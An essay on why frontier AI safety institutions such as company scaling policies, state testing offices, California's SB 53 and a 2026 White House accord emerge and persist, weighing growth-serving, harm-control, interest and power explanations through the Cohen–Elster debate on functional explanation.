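# Why frontier AI safety institutions exist and last: functional and political explanations

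## The institutions and what there is to explain about them

A frontier AI safety institution is a lasting body, rule or company policy meant to limit serious harm from the most capable AI systems. Such harm could occur if an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, broke into computer networks, or escaped the control of the company that built it. Nearly all of these institutions date from 2023 or later. Since then companies have written safety policies, governments have opened testing offices, a few legislatures have passed laws, and the White House has signed an accord with six firms.

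Most of this activity is still voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found only a few jurisdictions beginning to turn such practices into legal requirements. Companies have since rewritten their policies, and the United States has remade its testing office. Some observers think the institutions exist because they limit danger, others because they help AI to advance, and others point to profit or political strength. Judging these explanations requires knowing what the institutions are and what would count as explaining one.

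### Four kinds of institution

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy setting out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The earliest, the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took effect in September 2023. Originally, if a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help make dangerous weapons, the policy required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Anthropic (2026) wrote when announcing the policy's third version that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to *International AI Safety Report Second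 Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

State testing institutes are public offices whose technical staff examine AI models. The American one is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

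It is not entirely clear how far the federal government can hold a model back. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners see it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

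Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take when a model passes a threshold. They have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the law as a way to produce evidence. On this account, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

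Voluntary accords are joint promises without legal force. At the end of September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Deadlines came later, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

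These kinds of institution overlap. SB 53 made a company practice a legal duty, and Anthropic lists it among the laws its own policy helped to inform. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it meets binding duties under the EU's AI Act. In China, 17 companies signed nominally voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare these arrangements in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* and see the EU and the American states converging on the kind of framework that companies first wrote for themselves.

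### The record from 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Institution | Creator | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Biden administration and leading AI companies | Safe, secure and transparent development | Never binding; the Trump administration works through its own accord |
| Aug 2023 | Interim Measures for generative AI | Cyberspace Administration of China | Registration and a security assessment before release, for models able to sway public opinion | In force; aimed mainly at content and security |
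| Sep 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | At first, set safeguards at set capability levels; now also public roadmaps and risk reports | Version 3.4, effective July 2026 |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | UK government | Nothing by law; it tests models and studies safeguards | Operating |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | US Commerce Department | Nothing by law; it tests models | Operating without a permanent head; no longer publishes research |
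| Dec 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards at thresholds | Under revision since August 2026 |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies at the Seoul AI summit | A published safety framework from each signatory | Voluntary |
| Dec 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | 17 Chinese companies and a state-backed alliance | Assessment before release and testing throughout a model's life | Voluntary; new version in July 2025, with five further signatories |
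| Jul 2025 | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Union | A safety framework, risk tiers, and incident reports within as little as two days | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties |
| Jul 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Extra protection at "yellow lines"; possible limits on development or release at "red lines" | Voluntary model for developers |
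| Sep 2025 | SB 53 | California | A published framework that the developer must follow; incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| Dec 2025 | RAISE Act | New York | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Jun 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI security | President Trump | Nothing compulsory; early government access to new models | Testing framework final in August, still unpublished in September |
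| By Oct 2026 | Frontier AI law | Illinois | Annual independent audits of compliance | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Sep 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump administration and six companies | Internal controls, external auditors, board review | Non-binding; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

Several entries rest on recent reporting. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the revision of OpenAI's framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes the unpublished federal framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that the Illinois law was enacted, and Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives its audit date. Tam adds that Connecticut has a narrower law, which protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels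 for reporting risks.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Three serious frontier AI bills were under consideration in early December. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. California wants to go further than SB 53. On 18 November the state published recommendations for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

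### Emergence, persistence and form

The question of why an institution exists can be about its emergence, its persistence or its form. A question about emergence is how the institution came into being, and why in 2023 and not in 2019. A question about persistence is what has kept it going since, through changes of government and of competitive pressure. A question about form is why California required a published document when it could have required a licence before release. Explaining why California legislated at all doesn't explain that choice.

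Anthropic's policy shows how the answers can differ for a single institution. The company says it created the policy to prepare for risks that did not yet exist but might arrive quickly, to force itself to treat safeguards as a condition of launching models, and to set an example that rivals would follow.

In May 2025 Anthropic put the policy's stricter safeguards, which deal chiefly with chemical and biological weapons, into operation and found that it could do so alone and "at reasonable costs". This helps explain why the policy survived its first years, although nobody could have known it in September 2023, when the policy began. SB 53 later added a legal reason to keep a framework of some kind. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate documents, so the law alone doesn't keep this particular policy in place.

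The form these institutions take needs a separate explanation. In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic says it made the change because its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find the highest safeguards very hard to achieve.

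All of this is testimony from an interested party, and a sceptic may doubt any of it. The distinction would still hold, because even if the real motive in 2023 was publicity, that would not settle why the policy lasted or why it changed form in 2026.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether there is any persistence to explain, because they may differ on what counts as the same institution. Anthropic's policy has kept its name through nine versions, but its central promise has changed. CAISSI still has staff and a budget but no longer publishes research. Both have persisted if the name or the office only has to survive, but Anthropic's policy has persisted at best in part if the original constraint must still bind.

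### Effect, function, interest and power

An effect of an institution is anything it brings about, whether or not anyone wanted it. A function is an effect that helps to explain why the institution exists or lasts. The external auditors that the accord calls for may uncover dangerous behaviour in a model, and their work will certainly bring income to audit firms. Both are effects, but the income is a function only if it helps to explain why the audit requirement exists or lasts, for example because it leads audit firms to lobby for the requirement and so keep it in place. That lobbying would be a feedback mechanism, a causal route by which an institution's effect helps to bring about or maintain the institution. A functional explanation accounts for a thing by its effect, so it needs such a route if a later effect is to explain an earlier cause.

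An institution's function also differs from its purpose. The definition at the start of this section identifies institutions by what they are meant to do, but a body meant to limit harm may survive for a quite different reason. Its inclusion in the table is therefore not evidence about why it exists.

An interest is what a person, company or government stands to gain or lose from an arrangement. Power is the ability to push an arrangement through, shape it or block it when others want something else. Someone can easily have one without the other. For example, a person whose hospital depends on software that an AI system could attack has a strong interest in safeguards but almost no power over them. California has power because its legislature can bind developers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that, as a rule, only Congress can override such state laws, despite an executive order of December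 2025.

### Growth-serving and harm-control explanations

People who call safety institutions "functional" may mean either of two things. The growth-serving explanation is that these institutions exist or last because they help AI capabilities grow, while the harm-control explanation is that they exist or last because they limit the dangers of growing capabilities. Both explain an institution by an effect, and the two effects often occur together. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, so a safeguard that prevents an accident may protect both the public and the market for AI. If it does, its survival does not show which explanation is right.

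Safety measures that slow development help distinguish the growth-serving explanation from the harm-control explanation. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update notes that limiting certain capabilities can hinder commercial objectives. For example, a model that writes code well is valuable to honest customers but also useful for attacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it needs. If the growth-serving explanation is right, companies and governments should weaken or drop such measures once it is clear that they slow progress, unless they lead to enough later progress to make up for the delay. If the harm-control explanation is right, companies and governments should keep the measures for as long as the danger lasts and tighten them as it increases.

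A recent case shows how hard this is to apply. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay for safety reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first long stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also reports that the company shifted dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring. Amodei called the step precautionary and said that no incident had prompted it.

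This appears to be harm control at the expense of growth, but a defender of the growth-serving explanation can describe the six weeks as an investment. Amodei also argued that extraordinary care is the way to reach a future of abundance and scientific wonders, and the company's newly listed shares were up 8 per cent after the announcement.

That reply is open to abuse, since almost any delay might eventually benefit growth. The growth-serving explanation is testable only if its proponents specify in advance whose growth they mean (one company's, one country's or the whole field's) and over what period. The harm-control explanation is open to similar abuse. When Anthropic gave up its promise to act regardless of rivals, it argued that if careful developers stop while others press on, the least careful set the pace and the world may end up less safe. By that argument, even weakening a safety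 commitment counts as harm control. The argument may be correct, but anyone who relies on it needs to explain what a retreat for the sake of growth would have looked like instead.

Two other explanations compete with both of these. According to the interest explanation, the institutions exist because they profit the companies that shaped them. According to the power explanation, they take the form that the strongest governments, parties or coalitions could impose.

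Profit and growth can diverge, even though AI companies usually make money by building better models. An audit requirement that large firms can afford and small ones cannot would profit the large firms while slowing the field as a whole. If the requirement lasted, that would support the interest explanation and count against the growth-serving one, at least where growth means the field's growth. The power explanation bears most directly on the form an institution takes, because it concerns who could have blocked a stricter or looser version. We can investigate that for SB 53 or the accord without knowing whether either has made anybody safer.

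## How an effect can explain an institution

A safety institution has no effects until it exists, so it sounds odd to say that it exists because of its effects. Suppose a company publishes a testing policy in 2023, and in 2024 a legislature finds the policy reassuring and drops a plan to license AI models. The legislature's decision may well help the company keep building stronger models, but it can't have caused the policy, which was published a year earlier. Anyone who holds a growth-serving or a harm-control explanation has to explain how a later effect could help account for the institution. Philosophers and sociologists argued about this problem long before AI companies existed, mostly using Marx's theory of history as their example.

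### Explaining by a disposition

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in essays collected in Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986). Cohen argues that when we explain an event, e, functionally by its effect, f, we mean that e occurred because it *would* cause f. In other words, before e occurred, conditions were already right for something of its kind to bring about f, and this fact about the conditions explains e. He reaches this reading by ruling out two others. It can't be that e occurred because f occurred, since f came later, or that e occurred because it caused f, since e had already happened by the time it caused f.

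On this account, a disposition that exists before the institution explains it. In Cohen's example, shoe factories are large because large scale makes shoes cheaper to produce. The savings come only after a factory has grown, but it was already true that growth would bring them. Likewise, it may have been true in early 2023 that a published testing policy would reassure legislators. If it was, that fact could help explain the policy without a later event causing an earlier one.

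Cohen supports such explanations with a general law, as one might support an ordinary causal explanation with a law of nature. Jon Elster, his main critic, calls this a consequence law and writes its form as "If (if A, then B), then A." In Elster's illustration, A is upward social mobility and B is prosperity, so whenever social mobility would make a society more prosperous, it occurs. A growth-serving version would be that whenever a safety policy would help a company's models to advance, the company adopts one. A company that stood to gain from a policy and never adopted one would count against this law. A company that adopted a policy with nothing to gain would also count against it, though less directly, because Cohen wants the thing to appear when it would have the effect "and not otherwise".

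Cohen defended functional explanation, but he was stricter about it than his reputation suggests. He imagines ten communities, each close to falling apart for lack of a religion. A prophet visits all ten. One adopts his teaching and survives, and the other nine perish. The surviving community converted because its members liked the prophet's looks, so their need for a religion doesn't explain their conversion. Cohen complains that many Marxists miss this distinction. They show that a state policy is useful to capitalism and then, without further argument, treat its usefulness as the reason it exists.

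Cohen's more controversial claim is that we can know *that* a functional explanation holds before we know *how*. A child who knows nothing about friction or oxygen can still know that a match lit because someone struck it. Similarly, someone who knows no genetics but sees one insect species after another develop resistance to new pesticides may reasonably conclude that the insects have the resistance because it protects them. Darwin's theory explains how this happens. Cohen calls such a fuller explanation an elaboration, and he thinks social scientists may often have to do without one for a while.

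### Elster's five conditions

Elster, a political scientist who shared many of Cohen's interests, wanted a good deal more. Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, allows that an effect explains an institution only if five things are true:

1. The institution really has the effect.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who produce the institution do not intend the effect.
4. The people who benefit do not recognise the effect, or do not recognise that the institution causes it.
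5. The effect maintains the institution through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group that benefits.

Some explanations fail even the requirement that the effect be real. A testing policy that no legislator has heard of can't be surviving because it reassures legislators. To meet the requirement of a benefit, the theorist must name a group and a good, because for Elster a group benefits when it gets more of something it always wants more of. Anthropic's shareholders are a group in this sense, and perhaps so are the developers of frontier models taken together, but "AI development" is not.

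The two conditions about knowledge go back to the sociologist Robert Merton, who distinguished manifest functions, which people intend and recognise, from latent ones, which they neither intend nor recognise. Merton studied both, but Elster keeps only the latent ones. He thinks that if people foresaw the effect and built the institution to get it, their purposes already explain the institution without any mention of functions.

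Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, finds it paradoxical that on Elster's scheme an institution that openly serves its declared function has no functional explanation, since in ordinary speech a function is something like a purpose. Jackson also describes an intermediate case, in which nobody planned the effect but people later notice it and keep the institution because of it. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs counts this case as functional. It matters a great deal for AI companies, which revise their policies every few months based on how the last version worked.

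Elster's distinction affects what counts as evidence. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (Williams, Coskuner, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004), a set of notes from a graduate seminar, describes it as a distinction between anticipated and actual effects. If executives wrote a policy to win over legislators, their expectation explains the policy even if no legislator was ever won over. Evidence for that explanation would show what the executives believed in 2023. An explanation by actual effects requires that the policy did win over legislators and that this success helped keep the policy in place.

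The feedback condition comes from another sociologist, Arthur Stinchcombe, who thought functional explanations were ordinary causal theories with an unusual structure. In his model, a variable tends to stay steady, an arrangement helps keep it steady, and the variable in turn affects the arrangement. A thermostat works this way, and public trust in AI might too. An accident lowers trust, companies respond with more testing, trust recovers, and the pressure for more testing eases. Stinchcombe expected such systems to reach the same end by different routes. If trust drives the testing and something stops companies from testing, they should turn to another way of restoring trust, such as outside audits or a slower release.

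Stinchcombe also offered a rule of thumb for spotting a hidden function, which Williams and colleagues quote. If people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for an arrangement, and the arrangement keeps working where those reasons do not apply, one of its unrecognised consequences is probably keeping it in place. This is a useful hint, but inertia can produce the same pattern, as when a company keeps publishing a report only because that is somebody's job.

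### Missing mechanisms and the elastic time scale

Elster's chief complaint is that most functional explanations in social science identify an institution's benefit without showing the feedback loop. In his essay in Roemer's collection, he argues that this isn't enough, because the benefit may be an accident or a third factor may have produced both the institution and its usefulness.

Elster illustrates the third-factor problem with a case from the historian Paul Veyne. In classical antiquity, poor subjects tended to resign themselves to their rulers' power, which was useful to the rulers. On Veyne's account, which Elster accepts, severe inequality led people to resign themselves to what they could not change, and it also made their resignation valuable to the rulers. Resignation therefore appeared in just those societies where it was most useful. A consequence law seems to hold, that resignation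 occurs whenever it would help the rulers, even though on this account the benefit to the rulers did not cause it.

A growth-serving explanation of AI safety institutions faces the same difficulty. Fast progress in capabilities may frighten researchers into writing safety policies, and may also make those policies commercially useful because customers and governments have grown nervous too. Safety policies would then appear exactly where they help growth, even if that help had no part in producing them. A correlation between capability growth and safety institutions, however strong, can't rule this out. One would have to show how the policies' benefit to growth led labs to adopt or keep them.

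Elster's other well-known objection concerns time. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he accuses Marxist writers of claiming that the state serves capitalism whatever it does. When it acts against the interests of capitalists, they say it serves capitalism in the long run. By changing the period, a theorist can make nearly any institution look useful to nearly anyone.

He also argues that if an institution survives only through its effects on some group, its early effects should determine whether it lasts. If it hurts the group at first, it should disappear before the later benefits arrive. Only an agent with intentions can accept a loss now for the sake of a larger gain later. So anyone who explains an institution by its long-run benefit has to identify someone who foresaw that benefit, or something else that kept the institution going until the benefit arrived.

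Anthropic's delay of late 2026 can be read as an investment in later growth. Its executives can plan, and they may have accepted the delay for the sake of what would follow. That is a legitimate explanation, but it relies on intentions, so it needs evidence of what the executives expected. The field of AI as a whole has no executives, so anyone who says that safety rules persist because they slow the field now and speed it up in ten years needs to identify who is making the field accept the slowdown for the later gain.

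Cohen replied to Elster in the July 1982 issue of the sociology journal *Theory and Society* (volume 11, issue 4), which also carried Elster's attack. He accepted that there must be some mechanism, but argued that we can check a functional claim without knowing the mechanism first. We can look at parallel cases, some that fit the claim and some that might conflict with it, as we would with any other causal claim. He also admitted that Marxists had not yet elaborated their central theses well, but he thought this left the theses incomplete rather than false.

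By 1986 Elster had conceded part of this. In his essay in Roemer's volume, he grants that the idea of a consequence law is hard to fault in principle, and he retracts his earlier view that only a full feedback loop can improve a functional explanation. In his social mobility example, mobility brings able people into the ruling class, which makes the regime more prosperous. Prosperity makes the regime legitimate, and legitimacy leads people to seek personal advancement rather than revolution. Prosperity also creates openings for them. A historian who has traced the chain as far as legitimacy and openings knows more than one who knows only that mobility would bring prosperity, even without tracing the full loop back to mobility.

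His remaining objections were practical. Many of the grand cases have too few instances to support a law, since capitalism, for example, arose only once. It is also hard to establish when an arrangement is the best available for some purpose. Researchers' time is therefore better spent looking for a mechanism than for more confirming cases.

The practical objections seem to hold for AI safety institutions. The dozen or so company frameworks may be mostly copies of one instance, because the early ones followed Anthropic's closely. There are even fewer laws and state institutes. These are too few cases to establish a consequence law, so a functional explanation has to rely on mechanisms. This need not weaken the explanation. The philosopher Schwartz (1993) argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms provides a better foundation for functional explanations than Cohen's laws do, whatever Elster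 himself thought.

### Routes from the effect back to the institution

**Deliberate design** is the simplest route. The fact that an institution would have a certain effect leads people to believe that it would, and they create the institution because they want that effect. Cohen calls this a purposive elaboration and counts it as a functional explanation, but Elster does not. Design need not involve a conspiracy. In his essays in Roemer's book, Cohen remarks that people with similar interests meet constantly in government, at work and at leisure, and that a common policy can emerge without all of them ever meeting together. He also allows for self-deception, where a belief's usefulness influences people who would not admit it. For example, an executive may sincerely believe that a policy is the safest one partly because it lets her company release its next model on time.

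**Selection** requires no foresight. Cohen imagines firms that expand for silly reasons, because size carries prestige or because expansion eases quarrels between managers. If larger firms produce more cheaply, the ones that expanded will drive out the ones that did not. No single firm grew because growth saves money, but the savings explain why the industry has come to consist of large firms. The same could be said of the ten godless communities. The prophet's looks explain why one of them converted, while the need for religion explains why the only one left is religious. A selection explanation of safety policies would likewise explain why surviving AI companies have them, but not why Anthropic wrote the first one.

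Elster accepts in principle that market competition can work like natural selection, but he thinks social environments change so fast that institutions rarely catch up with them, whereas biological adaptation has more time. Frontier AI is close to a worst case for this kind of selection, because the models, the politics and the policies themselves have all changed greatly since 2023. Selection has also had only three years to operate, on a dozen or so companies. Competition between states could in theory select institutions too, but even fewer states are competing. If selection explains anything here yet, it is probably at a smaller scale, such as which kinds of test survive inside companies that run hundreds of them.

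**Learning by results** is faster. People try something, see how it turns out, and keep or change it accordingly. Cohen describes a related process, named after the biologist Lamarck, who thought that organs adapt through use during an animal's life and that offspring inherit the change. Cohen suggests that ideas adapt in a similar way, since a small change of emphasis can fit an old doctrine to a new use without anyone setting out to alter it. A company policy can adapt this way too. Staff may reinterpret "acceptable risk" a little before each launch, and after several launches the phrase may mean something that the people who wrote it would have rejected. If staff notice what they are doing, this becomes the in-between case that Jackson describes, in which people deliberately keep what they never planned.

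Learning can serve either growth or the control of harm, depending on which results people look at. A company that reviews its policy by counting the days its tests added to a launch will end up with different tests from a company that counts the dangerous behaviours its tests caught.

In a 1996 paper on functional explanation, the philosopher Philip Pettit added **virtual selection**, a mechanism that can explain something without ever operating. He illustrates it with a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they do not explain its path. But they would push it back if something knocked it sideways, which explains why its course is so secure.

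Suppose the staff of an AI company keep up its testing policy out of habit and never think about its commercial value. If someone proposed scrapping the policy, the sales department would point out that large customers ask about it, and the proposal would fail. The commercial effect explains the policy's resilience. It does not explain where the policy came from or why staff follow it from day to day, which they do out of habit.

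Pettit's idea suits cases where an institution looks useful but people seem to maintain it without thinking about its usefulness. It also makes functional explanations rather easy to assert. Anyone can claim that people would defend an institution because of its effect, but the claim can be tested only when the institution faces a real threat, such as a new chief executive, a funding crisis or a rival that drops its own tests. Observers can then see whether people defend the institution and whether they do so because of the supposed effect.

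### Benefits from cooperation

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala have a more general theory of what the effect is. In *The Functions of Institutions* they argue that institutions exist and persist because they generate cooperative benefits, gains that people can secure only by acting together. Traffic rules let drivers avoid one another, and money lets people trade without bartering. When "function" means the effect that explains why institutions exist, the function of institutions in general is to promote cooperation. Hindriks and Guala separate this from a second sense, in which an institution's function is its purpose of securing certain values through norms. They do not think a theory should define institutions by the values they promote.

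The theory fits part of the AI record. Several developers may each prefer that all of them test carefully rather than none, while none wants to be the only one to do so. Anthropic described a problem of this kind in 2026, when it wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Whether the joint benefit can sustain an institution depends on the kind of game the companies are playing. In what Elster, writing in Roemer's collection, calls an Assurance Game, each party wants to cooperate as long as the others do. Once companies expect one another to test, each has reason to continue, and the benefit helps sustain the practice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. Companies playing that game once would all skip the tests, however much they would gain together by running them. Cooperation can become rational if the game repeats,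 but Elster's conditions for this include uncertainty about when it will end, some concern for the long term, and good information about the other players' motives. A company that expects the race to end soon with one winner doesn't meet these conditions.

So a cooperative benefit is not enough to explain an institution. It also only partly explains the institution's form. Driving on the left and driving on the right prevent collisions equally well. Similarly, several schemes of AI testing might reassure developers about one another equally well but differ in who pays. The choice among these schemes may then reflect bargaining strength, which is part of the power explanation.

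Cooperation that benefits its participants can harm everyone else, as it does in a cartel. If the leading developers agreed on tests that all of them could easily pass, the agreement might be very stable, and the theory would correctly predict that it lasts, even though it would not control any harm.

### A company testing policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a convenient case for applying all of Elster's conditions. Suppose someone claims that the policy exists because it helps Anthropic's models advance, by keeping customers and lawmakers confident enough to give the company freedom to develop them.

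An effect can explain an institution only if the institution actually produces it. Anthropic found its stricter safeguards affordable, but that doesn't establish such an effect, because a policy that barely slows growth may still contribute nothing to it. Better evidence would be a customer who signed because of the policy, or a legislature that chose disclosure over licensing because companies already had frameworks. California's decision to turn a company practice into law is suggestive, but it would be stronger evidence if there were signs that the state would otherwise have chosen something stricter.

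The benefit has to go to an identifiable group, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate. But a milder law benefits every developer, so rivals who wrote no policy might have gained as much as Anthropic did. In that case the field as a whole gained more than Anthropic, and it is harder to see how the field's gain would keep Anthropic's policy going.

Growth is not among Anthropic's declared aims, but we can't tell from the company's own account whether the effect was unintended. It is harder to believe that the effect went unrecognised, because a company that sells to large firms and deals with legislators would surely notice if its safety policy helped with both. The claim almost certainly fails Elster's test on this point. He would call the explanation of the policy intentional, and he would be right about its creation in 2023, whatever Anthropic intended by it.

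The remaining requirement is a feedback loop. If the policy wins customers, the revenue might strengthen the people inside Anthropic who defend it, and they could then protect its budget at the next review. That would be the required kind of loop, passing through the company that benefits. To confirm it, we would want to know who argued for the policy at each revision and what reasons they gave.

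Even after Elster has reclassified the policy's origin, a functional explanation can still apply to its later revisions. The people who revised the policy could see how earlier versions had turned out, and they kept the safeguards they could manage but dropped the promise to act regardless of competitors. The policy's actual effects, good or bad, may have shaped those choices more than anything the founders foresaw. Van Parijs and Cohen count this kind of learning from results as functional, though Elster does not.

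Resilience is a separate matter, because a policy can outlast both the people who wrote it and their reasons. If new leaders at Anthropic cared nothing for the policy's original aims, it might still survive because customers wanted it or because it made accidents less likely. Either would be a functional explanation in Pettit's sense, but the first would support a growth account and the second a harm-control account.

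The industry-wide pattern might even meet all of Elster's conditions. Each company might write a policy for its own reasons, such as conscience or imitation. Companies with policies might then have fewer embarrassing accidents, attract more investment, and come to dominate the field, without anyone connecting the investment with the policies. Safety policies would then have become universal through an effect that no one intended or recognised. Selection has probably not had time to produce this pattern yet, but it could over a few decades.

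Even a functional explanation that passed every test would leave the institution's form largely unexplained. Jackson notes the standard difficulty that another institution might have performed the same function equally well. If outside audits would have reassured Anthropic's customers just as much as a published policy, the need to reassure them explains why the company did something, but not why it wrote a policy.

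## The case that capability growth explains the institutions

Cohen developed his account of functional explanation to defend the theory that people keep getting better at producing things and that their economic arrangements change to suit. The claim that AI safety institutions exist because they help AI advance has much the same structure, and critics have had decades to find the weak points in Cohen's theory.

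### Cohen's primacy thesis

In his first essay in Roemer's collection, Cohen explains the theory in Marx's terms. The productive forces are the tools, machines, raw materials and buildings people use to produce things, along with workers' strength, skill and technical knowledge. Cohen measures their growth by how little labour it takes to meet workers' basic physical needs. The relations of production are relations of economic power over labour and the means of production. A slave has no power over his own labour or the tools he uses, a serf has some power over both, and a wage worker has full power over his labour but none over the tools.

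Cohen's primacy thesis is that the level of the productive forces explains the relations of production. A society has the kind of relations it does because that kind suits the further development of its productive forces, given the level they have already reached. Cohen thinks this explanation has to be functional. Marx accepted that economic relations affect how technology develops, so he needed a way for technology to explain the relations that affect it.

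Cohen treats law similarly. He agrees that law determines economic power, since a factory owner controls his factory because he has a legal right to it. But he adds that the owner has this right because it belongs to a system of rights that sustains an economy in which private owners control factories. In his view, laws last while they support an economy that advances production, and they fall when they obstruct such an economy. The philosopher Joshua Cohen calls the general idea the social adaptation thesis: social arrangements "rise and fall" according to what they contribute to the growth of productive power.

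G. A. Cohen allows that relations of production that once suited the productive forces may come to hold them back, or "fetter" them. These relations can still continue for a time because the ruling class they favour is strong enough to keep them in place.

### The thesis applied to AI

Cohen never applied his thesis to AI. This section does so by analogy, replacing the productive forces with the capabilities of the most advanced models, and economic relations with safety institutions. The thesis then becomes that if safety institutions of a certain kind exist, it is because that kind suits the further growth of capabilities, given the capabilities already reached.

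Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would have been no use to a company whose model could barely write a coherent paragraph. Once models can give such help, the same test may persuade a government to allow the next model. So as capabilities grow, different institutions would help further growth, and according to the thesis, the institutions that exist change accordingly.

The analogy is loose in places. Safety institutions resemble the laws in Cohen's theory more than the relations of production, because they regulate companies without deciding who owns the models. Cohen also explains the rise and fall of whole economies over centuries, whereas the AI record covers a dozen or so companies over three years. Chibber (2011) explains in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory* that Cohen assumes people favour economic relations that spare them work. This points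 to a deeper difference, because almost everyone has some interest in working less, but plenty of people have no interest in more capable AI models, and some would pay to avoid them.

Cohen's argument requires both that economic relations exist because they advance production and that the level of production determines which relations would advance it. If the dominant ideology determined that instead, Cohen points out, the productive forces would lose their primacy. The same condition applies to AI. Suppose a testing law helps capabilities grow only because voters are frightened, and would only hinder developers if voters were calm. The law might still exist because it helps growth, but public opinion would explain it at least as much as capabilities do.

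### Competition between states

Cohen's thesis still needs a mechanism. In Chibber's reconstruction, Cohen's own answer is that individuals favour the relations that raise productivity, and their separate choices add up. Chibber finds this hard to believe because people rarely get to choose between economic systems, and those who gain power from an existing system will defend it even if another would be more productive.

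The philosopher Christopher Bertram suggested in 1990 that competition between states could explain the spread of more productive economic relations where individual choice could not. A state whose economic relations hold back production will eventually have less wealth and weaker armies than its rivals. It may lose to them, or its rulers may reform to avoid losing. Either way, the more productive relations spread without anyone having to compare all the possible systems in advance.

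Alan Carling similarly thinks that Cohen's version, which he calls intentional primacy, is untenable, but that a competitive version may be true. Chibber describes the history Carling has in mind. After the Black Death, lords across Europe faced the same collapse in population, but the outcome differed by region. French peasants kept their rights over land, while lords in eastern Europe forced their peasants into a new serfdom. English lords were too weak to impose serfdom but strong enough to stop peasants from securing the land, and this stalemate led to capitalist farming. The historian Robert Brenner, who developed this account, concludes that the struggle between lords and peasants decided the outcome. Carling accepts that, but adds that as long as feudal societies varied and the crises kept coming, one of them would eventually stumble into capitalism. That society's productivity would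 then let it displace the others.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls the general idea military-economic adaptationism. On this view, economic and military competition restricts the paths that technology and society can take together. Dafoe accepts that people shape technology, but he thinks that whether choice or competition matters more depends on the conditions, above all on the scale being considered. People may have much freedom within one country over a few years, but among many rival states over a long period, choices that weaken a state tend to disappear.

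California, the European Union and China have settled on different rules for AI. The argument would be roughly that some of these rules will let developers advance faster than others. If AI adds a lot to wealth and military strength, the states whose rules allow faster progress will pull ahead, and the others will adopt those rules or grow weaker. The rules that remain will suit capability growth and include whatever safety measures it turns out to need.

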